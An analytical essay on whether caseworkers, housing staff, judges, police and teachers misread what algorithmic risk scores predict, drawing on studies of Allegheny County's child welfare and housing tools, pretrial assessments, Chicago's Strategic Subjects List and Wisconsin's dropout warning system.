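These complaints make sense if workers were reading the score as advice. A score of 12 is weak advice because it doesn't favor either answer to a yes-or-no decision. An Allegheny screener who liked the tool said that it pulled everything together to "come up with the best possible solution", which also sounds more like a recommendation than a forecast. Allegheny has encouraged this reading by attaching default decisions to some of its highest and lowest scores. A worker who reads the score as advice may not have any predicted event in mind, so she may not be confusing placement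 with maltreatment.

Workers in Douglas County may have had good reason not to use the percentages. Eiermann and colleagues point out that placement rates differed only moderately across the middle of the scale, so workers may have looked at them and found nothing useful. A well-informed team could also decide that a 5 percent chance of removal doesn't settle whether to investigate. But the teams never discussed the percentages, even to dismiss them, so we can't tell from the recordings whether anyone reasoned this way.

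### Do workers mistake removal for maltreatment?

Much of the evidence for this claim consists of people describing their colleagues. The Allegheny supervisor whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed worried about how screeners might read the score, but did not describe a screener who had misread it. In late 2016, a staff member from the county's quality assurance and analytics teams told Hornby Zeller Associates that the point that the score is not about the current allegations "needs to be said often because people forget". This evidence is a little stronger, because it suggests the speaker had seen colleagues forget. A second staff member wanted the county to clarify the word "risk". In the tool, it meant the risk of a future report or placement, but staff knew it best as an imminent risk of serious harm.

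The evaluators made a related mistake themselves. Right after the remark about people forgetting, they said the score took into account the household's history "along with the current allegation", but the version in use at the time did not include the allegation.

Allegheny's screeners had a reason not to treat "risk" as another word for present danger. When the county introduced the AFST, it began asking them to rate risk and safety separately, as Timothy Byrne did when he entered "Low risk" and "No safety threat". The software locked both ratings once the score appeared, and one staff member asked the county to stop locking them so that workers could adjust them later. A screener who saw a 19 could sensibly raise the risk rating, but raising the safety rating would probably mean misreading the score. The evaluators don't say which rating this staff member wanted to change.

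Workers' remarks about their own cases are better evidence than other people's accounts, but many of the remarks can be explained in more than one way.

| Remark | If the worker misread the target | If the worker knew the target |
|---|---|---|
| An Allegheny screener wrote that the score "frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on" | Expected the score to describe the current incident | Thought a two-year forecast was beside the point |
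| An Allegheny supervisor said that truancy "doesn't put a 15 or 16-year-old kid at high risk" | Took "high risk" to mean danger from the reported problem | Doubted that the teenager's history made removal likely |
| An Allegheny screener expected a high score for a niece who is "really a good mother" | Took a high score as a verdict on the mother | Thought it unfair to investigate a good mother because of a forecast |
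| A Douglas caseworker said of a 19, "I'm not hearing that [the child] is malnourished" | Looked for present neglect to justify the score | Thought that conditions at home made removal unlikely |

The supervisor's remark about truancy comes closest to a clear misreading. The supervisor said it was easy to tell when a score would appear wrong, and gave the example of a high score on a referral made only because a teenager was missing school. Truancy may not be dangerous, but a forecast of removal could still be right, particularly if the teenager has a long agency history. The same supervisor described staff puzzling over a score of 19 when they could see nothing on the page to explain it. In both comments, the supervisor was comparing the score with the seriousness of the current report. But the supervisor also objected that the tool drew on records from programs that had nothing to do with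 whether a child went to school. Someone who understood what the score predicts could make the same complaint about the model's inputs.

The common claim is therefore false of the workers who named the target and unproven for the rest. The Douglas recordings are better evidence of vagueness, and the Allegheny interviews of informed disagreement. Neither study shows how widespread any of these readings is.

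### How a different time window can look like distrust

Allegheny's managers intended screeners to weigh the score together with the current allegation. They thought the model was best at judging longer-term risk, and they left the allegation out of the first version because a screener could assess it without help. In its 2019 list of frequently asked questions, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that screeners were not yet fully weighing the two together. It said the field had long concentrated almost exclusively on the allegation, and that the department's work to move staff from "an allegation-only focus" toward an understanding of "latent risk" was "just beginning".

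The managers' main evidence was how often staff set the score aside. Supervisors followed the high-risk protocol in only about 61 percent of the referrals it covered. The department said this was because many of the children were older and the allegations "do not feel like abuse/neglect to the call screening staff". It added that hospital data showed these children were at elevated risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. On this account, screeners were overlooking real danger because it did not resemble what they usually looked for.

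The workers who spoke to Kawakami and colleagues described the same behavior differently, saying they based their decisions on evidence of immediate risk to the child. Some rejected long-term risk as a basis for screening, and others were unsure how to use it. Workers in both groups could still accept the forecast as accurate.

A worker could believe the score and still close the referral. In the 2018 AFST's test records, about 55 of every 100 children with a score of 20 entered care within two years. If those removals were spread evenly over the 104 weeks, about one in 200 of these children would enter care in the first week. A screener who found no sign of immediate danger would therefore have no reason to think the forecast was wrong, but she might still see no grounds for an investigation that day.

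But removals are probably not spread evenly. The department reports that about 9 percent of the discretionary referrals investigated under the first version led to a child's removal within 90 days. In its 2010 to 2014 records, 13 percent of investigated children entered care within two years. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading, because one counts referrals, the other counts children, and they cover different years, but together they suggest that a sizable share of removals come early. If half of the 55 children entered care at an even pace over the first 13 weeks, about two in 100 would enter in the first week.

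That is still a small chance, but it matters for the argument between managers and workers. Both tend to talk about the score as if it concerned the distant future, but the two-year window opens on the day of the referral. A worker who dismisses a high score because it is only about later is misreading it, as is a worker who sees it as a sign of danger tonight.

Some workers distrusted the tool. Only half of the screeners in the 2017 survey were confident that it could accurately assess the risk of placement or re-referral, although all but one said they understood what it predicted. One screener doubted the forecast because the tool couldn't allow for families who were getting help and improving. This is a sensible objection to a prediction about the next two years, but it would make little sense if the score measured present danger. An Allegheny supervisor lost faith in the tool after a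 score fell from 14 to 7 when nothing about the case seemed to have changed. Yet all four supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they used the score when they were unsure about a decision, so they evidently thought it had some value.

One way to separate these explanations is to ask a worker who has closed a referral with a score of 20 how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. If she says about 50 percent, she believes the forecast but disagrees about what to do with it. If she says 10 percent, she doubts the forecast. If she says the child is safe tonight and thinks that answers the question, she has misunderstood what the score predicts.

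In 2018 the county added the current allegations to the model in response to screeners' complaints. The department had not planned to do this, but wrote that it gave way to the screeners because the change "increased their confidence in the score". The change was a reasonable response to workers who thought the tool was missing important information, but it didn't address objections to the two-year window, because the score still predicted placement over the same period. Workers were still making that objection when Kawakami and colleagues interviewed staff about three years later.

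Managers and screeners may disagree less about older children than the number of overrides suggests. The department has said that it should consider how to divert these young people from the child welfare system to services that suit them better. A supervisor who closes a truancy referral with a high score may also think that a child abuse investigation is the wrong response. The department is concerned that closing the referral does nothing about the other risks these teenagers face, such as self-harm.

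## What happens when a score predicts service use and workers need to judge need?

Agencies that house homeless people face a similar problem. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development requires the local homeless services it funds to put the most vulnerable people first, but nobody records vulnerability directly. Some agencies therefore rank applicants by a forecast of recorded events, such as hospital stays and jail bookings. These events depend partly on how badly off a person is and partly on whether they come into contact with a hospital or the police.

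Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, studied one of these scores under the pseudonym Housing Allocation Algorithm (HAA). A county worker asks an applicant a few questions to check that they are eligible for an assessment, then presses a button. The software pulls the applicant's records from the county's data warehouse and forecasts three events over the next 12 months if the person remains without housing:

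- more than four emergency room visits
- at least one mental health inpatient stay funded by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes
- at least one jail booking

It turns these forecasts into a score from 1 to 10 that determines the applicant's position on the waiting lists. The county can house fewer than half of the people who need housing, so applicants with low scores may get none.

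### How several forecasts become one number

Kuo and colleagues say only that HAA is used in a US county. More has been published about how a similar score, the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), is calculated. Allegheny County introduced the AHA in August 2020. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* that the original AHA used three models to predict a jail stay, a Medicaid-funded psychiatric hospital stay, and four or more emergency room visits, all within 12 months. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The software converts these scores to points, adds them up and sorts the totals into ten bands.

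In August 2025 the county added a fourth forecast, of any shelter stay or contact with street outreach workers, and gave it half of the total weight. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) shows how many points each forecast earns. A score of 20 on the homelessness model is worth 15 points, and a score of 5 to 9 is worth three. On each of the other models, the same scores are worth five points and one point. Two very different people can therefore end up with the same total:

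| Forecast | Top score for homelessness, 5 to 9 on the rest | 5 to 9 for homelessness, top score on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter or street outreach | 15 | 3 |
| Emergency room visits | 1 | 5 |
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 1 | 5 |
| Jail booking | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

A worker who saw only the final number could not tell whether the person was likely to return to a shelter or to be in and out of hospital and jail.

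Even the highest score does not make any one of the original events more likely than not. Of the people with an AHA score of 10, 46 percent later make four or more emergency room visits, 39 percent enter jail and 29 percent have a psychiatric hospital stay. Those rates are about twice the average for everyone assessed, or a little more. A worker who takes a 10 to mean that a person will be hospitalized overestimates the risk.

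The county's description of the forecast is also slightly inaccurate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines the score as the likelihood of these events if people "remain unhoused over the next 12 months". But the analysts fitted the updated models to people the county had not assigned to its two main housing programs, and many of them probably found housing on their own. Only about 32 percent of the people in the training data had any recorded shelter stay or outreach contact in the following year. The score therefore estimates what tends to happen without the county's help, whether or not people remain unhoused.

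A forecast of what happens without help is still the right one for deciding who should get it. The updated AHA makes this forecast, whereas the AFST estimates what happens if the agency steps in. To estimate what happens without housing, the analysts gave extra weight to people who didn't receive it but closely resembled those who did. Zhang and Coston's formula weights closed referrals in a similar way.

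### Need that leaves no record

W2, a county worker in Kuo and colleagues' HAA study, described a person who goes to the emergency room every week for two years and then stops. Workers later find that the person has moved into a tent. W2 thought this person's health was "probably worse" than during the weekly visits. A model that forecasts emergency room visits will almost certainly give weight to recent ones, so the person's score would tend to fall as their health declined. The lower score could still be accurate, because someone who has given up on hospitals may not go to one next year.

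W2 said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". People in the study also explained why they or their clients stayed away from services. A formerly homeless man went to a hospital in so much pain that he could hardly move, but left after staff searched him three times. A woman said that doctors had misdiagnosed her cancer because they thought she had come for free opioids. A medical outreach provider worried most about people who sleep beside busy intersections so that the traffic drowns out the voices in their heads, and who are never admitted to a psychiatric ward.

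Two people who are equally likely to fall ill can get very different forecasts if one goes to the emergency room far more readily, like the two invented families in equal danger.

Another county worker, W1, described the case that best shows the difficulty. A man with a diagnosis of schizophrenia had been living in abandoned houses for two years, and his HAA score was 3. W1 had to file a special request because he would not be served in the ordinary way with that score. Kuo and colleagues present cases like this one as possible errors in HAA's scoring. The score was a poor forecast if the man was likely to enter a hospital or jail. But someone living out of sight in abandoned houses might easily go a year without entering either, and then the forecast would be good even though the score was a terrible guide to whether he needed a home. The researchers don't report what happened to him over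 the following year, so we can't tell whether the forecast was good.

Service use can also overstate illness. Some county workers expected that people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Such visits still indicate need, since a person who goes to a hospital to keep warm may not need a doctor but does need housing.

Some evidence from Allegheny County supports W2's point about missing records. Staff there use a questionnaire, the Alt-AHA, for people with a short or patchy history in the county's data. Its developers designed it so that a 10 would mean about the same risk as a 10 on the AHA. Cheng and colleagues found that the two scores were unrelated (a correlation of −0.02) among the 399 assessments of single adults that included both. People with AHA scores of 1 to 3 typically scored higher on the questionnaire, though some of that difference is inevitable when two scores are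 unrelated and one is near the bottom of the scale. Still, the lack of correlation suggests that at least one of the scores was a poor measure of these people's risk, and staff already had reason to doubt the AHA because it relied on their records.

### Did caseworkers take the score for a measure of need?

The HAA study does not show that they did. Only four of its 21 participants were county workers who ran HAA as part of their jobs. Another 12 were or had been homelessness service users or people living without housing, and five worked for nonprofits. The four county workers all belonged to a field unit that mainly does street outreach, and they had worked there for 18 months to three years. The researchers reached them through their supervisor.

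Outreach workers spend their days with people who avoid offices and hospitals, so they probably see more of HAA's failures than other staff do. The researchers did not recruit any of the county office staff who run HAA when applicants get in touch. Those workers might have a higher opinion of the score or think less about what it leaves out.

The study's method creates a bigger problem for finding out what workers believed. In sessions that averaged 108 minutes, the researchers used comic strips to take each participant through HAA's design, including the events it predicts. Participants suggested ideas for a blank panel and then saw what the developers had done. The researchers analyzed the answers to all the strips together, and participants sometimes went back to earlier strips after learning more. The findings therefore show what four workers thought of HAA's targets once they knew them,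 but not what they would have said a score of 8 meant the day before the interview, in a job where the county kept them from learning how it calculated the scores.

The workers' comments suggest that they were not confused about what the score predicts. W2 clearly distinguished between going to the hospital and being ill. W1 hoped that the process would "ideally see people more vulnerable floating to the top", but this describes the purpose of the waiting list, not what HAA predicts. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) also interprets the study as showing that participants questioned whether the proxies were valid, which they could do only if they recognized them as proxies.

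Workers compared HAA's scores with their own impressions of how vulnerable people were, but this doesn't show that they believed the score measures vulnerability, because the county's procedure requires the comparison. It lets workers run an alternative questionnaire when they think HAA's score doesn't reflect an applicant's vulnerability. Workers would follow the same steps whether they knew what HAA predicts or thought it measures need.

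### Official language and waiting-list rules

Official documents equate the score with need much more openly than the workers did. Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the AHA as the county's "primary tool for assessing need for housing services". The same document accurately lists the four events that the score predicts and calls them "indicators of harm", but a hurried reader could still come away thinking that the score measures need. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, the department's web page about a related model that forecasts long shelter stays, moves from "people with the greatest need" to "individuals at highest-risk" in the next sentence, as if these were the same people.

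The county's rules have the same effect as its language. When a unit becomes vacant, the county offers it to the person or family with the highest AHA score on the relevant list. Some programs serve only particular groups, such as veterans, and a coordinator makes the final decision. In practice, the people most likely to get a place in the two main programs are single adults who score 10 and families who score 7 or more. A single adult who scores 7 could still be far from the top of the list, even if they are in desperate need and a worker is certain of it.

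Cheng and colleagues show how strongly such a rule can shape decisions. They studied 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022 and calculated an AHA score for each person, including those assessed before the tool existed. Before the county introduced the AHA, the score was unrelated to enrollment in a housing program once the researchers adjusted for eligibility. Afterward, each additional point was associated with about 35 percent higher odds of enrollment.

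Enrollment probably shifted in August 2020 because the county changed the ranking, not because staff changed their minds about who needed housing. The pandemic also changed housing policy and the mix of applicants at about that time, so the AHA may not account for the whole shift. Cheng and colleagues note that strict eligibility rules leave housing workers much less discretion than child welfare screeners have. A Pittsburgh call screener who misreads a 19 might make a different decision, but a housing worker's reading of a 7 makes less difference because the person's place in line depends mainly on the number.

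### What other field studies add

Other researchers have studied how housing workers use scores, mostly from questionnaires. The most widely used questionnaire is the VI-SPDAT, which adds up points for a person's answers about their health, drug use and risky behavior. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an interview study by Karusala and colleagues in which some workers reassessed clients whose scores did not match how vulnerable they seemed, in order to justify matching them to a particular service. These workers evidently trusted their own judgment of need and tried to bring the score into line with it. But they were using a questionnaire that its makers offered as a measure of vulnerability, so we can infer little from their behavior about how they would interpret a forecast of jail bookings.

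Tracey and Garcia's *Intermediation* examines how frontline workers put algorithmic prioritization into practice. Soonavala and Tracey (2025) draw on it in *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight*, and Moon and colleagues cite it for the finding that keeping up with data requirements can pull workers away from direct care. This finding matters to anyone who hopes workers will make up for what a score misses, because doing so takes time, but it isn't evidence about what workers think a score predicts.

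*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) analyzes placements that caseworkers in St. Louis made from 2007 to 2014, when they had no score to follow. A few simple rules, based on facts such as age, income and calls to the hotline, predicted many of the decisions, and the paper treats the rest as the workers' discretion. Workers mostly used discretion for less vulnerable households. When they moved such a household from an emergency shelter to more intensive transitional housing, it stood to gain more than a randomly chosen household.

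The researchers used a model to estimate those gains, based on who would stay out of homelessness. If the estimates are roughly right, the St. Louis workers were weighing how much a household would benefit as well as how vulnerable it was. A forecast of hospital or jail use doesn't measure that benefit. A person may be very likely to end up in jail with or without an apartment, while a less troubled person might avoid years of homelessness with a few months of help. One of the HAA workers made a similar point about "folks that are pretty stable" who need only a small push.

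Toronto has avoided predicting risk in its intake process. Workers record what support a client needs immediately, such as identity documents, and update the record as they learn more. This process records clients' needs but doesn't rank them, and an agency with too few homes still has to choose who gets one. Moon and Guha reviewed 57 papers on algorithms and found that just over half of the models did predict risk. These models mainly ranked who should receive services without fully accounting for what each person needed.

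### The case for predicting service use

A psychiatric hospitalization or a night in jail is bad in itself, whatever else it indicates. Both are also on record for most people, so nobody has to remember them accurately or admit to them during a crisis. A nonprofit worker who criticized HAA for measuring costs to powerful institutions also conceded that these might be "the best proxies that exist."

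The best evidence for the proxies is their link with death, which counts as harm whether or not the person went to a hospital. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that people in the top tenth of predicted risk were 2.09 times as likely to die within 12 months as everyone else. This suggests that the score reflects more than a person's willingness to use emergency rooms. But that ratio also implies that about four in five of the deaths occurred outside the top tenth.

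The questionnaires had problems too. Allegheny's VI-SPDAT interview took 45 minutes and included questions about drug use, sex and self-harm. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) lists reducing the trauma of that interview among the reasons for developing the AHA. People who are too ill or too frightened to describe their troubles can score low on a questionnaire, just as people who avoid hospitals can score low on the AHA. Others learn what to say. "I'm a really good test taker," a participant in the HAA study said of the alternative questionnaire. "That's how I got in."

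The VI-SPDAT was also unfair to Black applicants, according to several studies. In Allegheny County, white single adults averaged 8.4 and Black single adults 7.5. People of both races with the same score were equally likely to enroll, so white applicants enrolled more often overall. Under the AHA, Black applicants had a slightly higher average score, but white applicants still enrolled more often. Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the new tool had narrowed the gap. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that Los Angeles officials stopped using the VI-SPDAT to rank people and now use a revised version only to decide who is eligible.

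Allegheny County can also cite the AHA's accuracy. The AHA ranks a person who will have one of its four events above a person who will not between 66 and 72 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 59 percent for the VI-SPDAT. This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the AHA was built to predict hospital and jail use and the VI-SPDAT was designed for something else. Critics of the AHA also doubt that hospital and jail use is the right thing to predict. But the VI-SPDAT failed a fairer test too. In 2018 the county found that VI-SPDAT scores did not significantly predict whether people would return to homeless services.

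### What changed when developers changed the target

The best-known attempt to fix a target of this kind involves the health care score, mentioned earlier, that predicted spending. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in *Science* in 2019. US health systems used the score to find patients with complex needs and offer them a program of extra care. The researchers could compare the score with diagnoses and test results, a check on need that housing researchers don't have. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score.

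Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up about 14 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and about 27 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. With the score's manufacturer, the researchers also tested a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. This test used stored records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals have since switched to a better target.

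Doctors had a chance to correct the original score, because the health system asked them to consider patients with moderately high scores for the program. Enrollment records suggest that they made up for only a small part of the racial gap. Those records can't show what the doctors believed. Some may have mistaken a cost forecast for a measure of illness, and others may have known the difference but had no time to review each case.

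Allegheny County's 2025 update is the nearest equivalent in housing. The county added future homelessness to the AHA because the old score barely predicted it. The old version ranked a person who would be homeless again above one who would not only 54 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, and the update raised this to 68 percent. Allegheny County Department of Human Services compared what happened to people who would have scored 8 to 10 under each version:

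| Outcome | Old AHA | Updated AHA |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter stay or street outreach contact | 41% | 56% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 34% | 34% |
| Jail booking | 28% | 28% |
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 15% | 17% |
| Death from any cause | 4.5% | 4.4% |

The update identified many more people who would be homeless again and predicted the other outcomes almost as well as before. The department concluded that it did not substantially change who gets housing. That is fair for race, but women's share of the single adults who score 10 fell from 30 to 23 percent, and the share of families scoring 7 or more that are headed by women fell from 83 to 71 percent. The department attributes this to men's higher rate of homelessness in the year after an assessment, which is 38 percent compared with 26 percent for women.

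Those percentages count only people who stayed in a shelter or met an outreach worker, so the new target is another measure of service use. A man who spends the year in an abandoned house, and whom no outreach worker finds, would count as not having been homeless. The percentages also leave out a woman who sleeps on a friend's couch, or goes back to a violent partner because she has nowhere else to go. The county does ask applicants about domestic violence separately and keeps some beds for people fleeing it.

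## Has the same misreading been documented in courts, policing, schools or job centres?

The closest parallel is in Chicago, where police searched a list of likely homicide victims for suspects. This shows how they used the list, but it doesn't establish what they thought it predicted. In interviews about pretrial risk scores, some judges clearly knew what the scores forecast, while others made remarks that are hard to interpret. Wisconsin's schools had a dropout warning system with labels that were easy to misread. Its evaluators measured its accuracy and its effect on graduation, but did not ask educators what they thought the labels meant.

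Employment offices in several countries score jobseekers on their risk of long-term unemployment. A caseworker could mistake a high score for a sign that someone isn't trying to find work. Only evidence from caseworkers, not findings about judges or police officers, could show that any of them make this mistake.

### Pretrial scores in court

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial, and on what conditions. The judge has to consider whether the defendant will return to court and whether the public will be safe. The hearing often lasts about five minutes.

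Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which makes predictions from a defendant's age and criminal history. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) lists the three outcomes the PSA predicts: a missed court date, any new arrest, and new violent criminal activity. The tool scores each of the first two from 1 to 6 and gives a yes-or-no flag for the third. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to turn these results into a recommendation.

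A missed court date is a poor measure of flight, because one defendant may have left the state while another couldn't get a ride. For this reason, NAPSA, the national association of pretrial agencies, calls "failure to appear" an overly broad category. Similarly, shoplifting can count as a new arrest but hardly shows that someone is dangerous. In *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (2016), the legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin argues that judges and statutes confuse the risk of flight with danger. Her *Defining Flight Risk* proposes dividing people who miss court into three groups. These legal arguments show why a misreading would matter, but they don't establish whether judges make it.

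DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. One judge pointed out that a poor defendant's score might reflect a lack of transportation to the courthouse rather than a risk to public safety. Another said that people charged with public nuisance offenses often had very high scores because they were likely to miss court. She thought keeping them in jail was counterproductive and was inclined to override the recommendation. Both judges understood that a high score could come from missed court dates alone.

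A third judge came closer to a misreading. The judge found it hard to release someone charged with burglary, but said the data showed that "this person isn't coming back with another burglary". The PSA doesn't forecast burglary in particular, and even the lowest score leaves some chance of an arrest. The judge may just have been speaking loosely, since the point of the remark was that the research deserved more trust than a judge's instincts.

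The researchers concluded that judges had a limited understanding of risk tools and needed "to know exactly what is being predicted". But they set out to learn how judges define risk and how they view the tool and its possible racial bias. They do not report testing whether anyone could name the three targets.

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts that each used a different tool. They made up 44 percent of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there, a high share because judges rarely agree to take part in research. Many compared the score with the seriousness of the charge, much as child welfare screeners compared their scores with the current allegation.

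A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. The score was high, and the recommendation was maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. She rejected the recommendation "because that's based on a long criminal history". If Garcia expected the score to measure how dangerous this person was, she misread it, because a long record does make another arrest likely. But she could also have believed the forecast and thought the risk of another minor drug arrest was a bad reason to put an ankle monitor on a 62-year-old.

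Some months later, Esthappan watched Judge Garcia detain a man with a low score whose case involved a high-capacity gun magazine. Garcia told the court that the charge outweighed the score. She was treating the forecast and the charge as separate considerations, which makes it more likely that she understood the difference.

Another judge, Williams, worried that her county's tool gave too much weight to unemployment and unfinished schooling. "But does that necessarily mean they're a danger? No," she said. Her remark is the best candidate for a judge mistaking the score for a measure of danger, since unemployment might help predict missed court dates without indicating danger. But Williams also had a legal duty to consider public safety, so she may have been asking whether the score was relevant to that duty. Judge Hall accurately described the score as covering a defendant's "likelihood to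 appear and rearrest".

A judge's choice of words is weak evidence of whether the judge understands what a tool predicts. Esthappan, a sociologist who studies these tools, repeatedly describes them as estimating "flight and rearrest risks", apparently using "flight" as shorthand for missing court. A judge who says "flight risk" may be using the same shorthand.

### What a violence flag means

The PSA's violence flag is easier to misread than its scores because the screen shows only yes or no. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analyzes court data from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Among people released between October 2017 and December 2018, about 1 percent of those with the flag were charged with a new violent crime before their case ended, compared with about half of 1 percent of those without it. A judge who took the flag to mean that such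 a charge was likely would have been mistaken, since about 99 in 100 flagged people did not face one.

However, the 1 percent figure covers only defendants who were released. More than half of the county's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. If judges detained the most dangerous ones, the rate among everyone with the flag could be higher. This is another example of decision dependency, caused here by jail rather than an investigation.

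Advocates told The Appeal that judges detain so many of these defendants because they overestimate the threat. The detention rate fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Judges in one of the courts Esthappan studied said they did not want to end up in the newspaper for a decision made that day. A judge with that fear might detain someone even knowing that the chance of violence was 1 percent.

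Kentucky's court system may have given some judges the wrong figure for its violence flag. Its training materials stated that people with the flag were 17 times more likely to commit violence. A study of more than 160,000 defendants released in the state had found that 3 percent of people with the flag were arrested for new violent offenses, compared with 1 percent of defendants overall. When The Appeal asked about the discrepancy, a court spokesperson said the 17-times figure was a mistake.

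"Violent" can also mean different things in different places. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, mostly staff of pretrial agencies, and found that the PSA's categories did not match local criminal codes neatly. Someone has to decide which crimes count as violent, and counties in the same state had decided differently. In Chicago, the mayor objected that the definition behind the scores left out gun possession. A judge who considers anyone with a loaded gun dangerous could be surprised by a missing flag without misunderstanding the law or the facts of the case.

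Expressing risk as a percentage doesn't remove the problem. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave hypothetical cases to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defense attorneys across the country. Some participants saw a single probability of 30, 40 or 50 percent, and others a range from 30 to 50 percent. The format made no difference to their decisions. They interpreted the number subjectively or made up their own criteria for what counted as risky.

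The researchers call for more training in interpreting risk information. But according to The Appeal, the law professor Sandra Mayson has noted that the Supreme Court gives no clear guidance on how much risk justifies detention. People who set their own thresholds may be filling that gap rather than misunderstanding the forecast.

Riley also heard that judges draw conclusions from a missing score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and a defendant who doesn't have one gets no score. A public defender said that courts hold this against the defendant as a failure to cooperate. But pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that defendants had refused interviews when nobody had offered them one. If so, judges may be blaming some defendants for missing interviews they were never offered. The claim about how judges interpret a missing score comes from a lawyer,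 and Riley interviewed only one judge in Virginia.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people. The department said the program aimed to find people at risk of being involved in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators. But the model behind the first list forecast only who would become a homicide victim, according to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by the research organization RAND.

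The model used two counts for each person, neither of which showed whether they had ever fired a gun. The first was the number of people arrested with them who later died by homicide. The second was the number of homicide victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone arrested with them. Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the predicted risk by more than the one before.

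The RAND researchers held 43 interviews with commanders or their deputies, covering all 22 police districts, and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. Most districts did little with the list. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention it, and commanders had no specific instructions about what to do with the people on it. They generally told officers to visit these people at home or to make contact when they noticed them in the street.

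Some of the guidance treated listed people as offenders. At a few meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain them long term instead of arresting them for minor offenses. The department also told the researchers that, after a shooting, police looked at people on the list as possible suspects.

Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being on the list made no clear difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed over the following year, but listed people had 2.88 times the odds of being arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that the search for suspects could explain the difference in arrests. However, police arrested only nine listed people for shootings, compared with five in the matched group.

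A commander who thought the list named likely shooters would have used it this way, but so might one who knew it named likely victims. The people who get shot in Chicago and the people who shoot them overlap heavily, so a list of likely victims is a reasonable place to look for suspects. The interviews covered the list's quality, its uses and possible improvements, but the published findings don't report what commanders thought it predicted.

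In at least one district, police described the forecast correctly. The commander or her designee visited listed people at home with someone from a nonprofit, to tell them or their families that they were at heightened risk of being killed. Saunders and colleagues suggest that other commanders may have hesitated to act without orders because the list identified these people as potential victims.

The department's written instructions made it easy to mistake a forecast of likely victims for a list of offenders. Fox News' *Chicago police push back on criticism of crime prediction system* quotes a directive for the pilot that required police to inform each person of the "consequences for deciding to engage or continue in gun violence". An officer who followed it would have addressed a likely victim as a likely shooter, whatever the officer believed about the list.

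Officers could also have misread the highest score as near certainty that a person would be killed. The developers capped scores at "500+", which meant at least 500 times the general public's risk of being killed. In the following year, three of the 426 people on the list, or 0.7 percent, died by homicide. That is more than 200 times the rate for Chicago residents without a criminal record. The researchers didn't report whether officers misread the score this way.

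These findings apply only to the first phase of the project, as the Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) calls it. By the time of that statement, the developers were on their fourth version of the list and were measuring its success by how many people became involved in gun violence, as shooters or victims. An officer who wrongly read the first version as a forecast of involvement in shootings would have been closer to the truth about the fourth.

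### Wisconsin's dropout warning

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) scores students from 0 to 100. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defines the score as the likelihood that a student graduates within four years of entering high school. This is not exactly a prediction of dropping out, because a student who needs a fifth year counts the same as one who leaves at 16. A high score is good, unlike in the other systems described here.

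The dashboard labelled a student "high risk" if their score plus its margin of error was below a threshold of 78.5, "low risk" if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate" otherwise.

Two students who both score 75 have the same predicted chance of graduating on time, but they can get different labels. If the first has a margin of 2, the top of the range is 77 and the label is "high risk". If the second has a margin of 5, the range runs from 70 to 80 and the label is "moderate". "Moderate" meant that the model couldn't place the student clearly on either side of the line, but a counselor would naturally take it to mean a middling risk. When a new state exam widened the margins in 2016, more students became "moderate" for that reason alone.

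Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that about 70 percent of students labelled "high risk" graduated on time, compared with nearly 97 percent of "low risk" students and about 90 percent of students statewide. The label was informative, but a teacher who read it as a prediction that a student would drop out would have been wrong most of the time.

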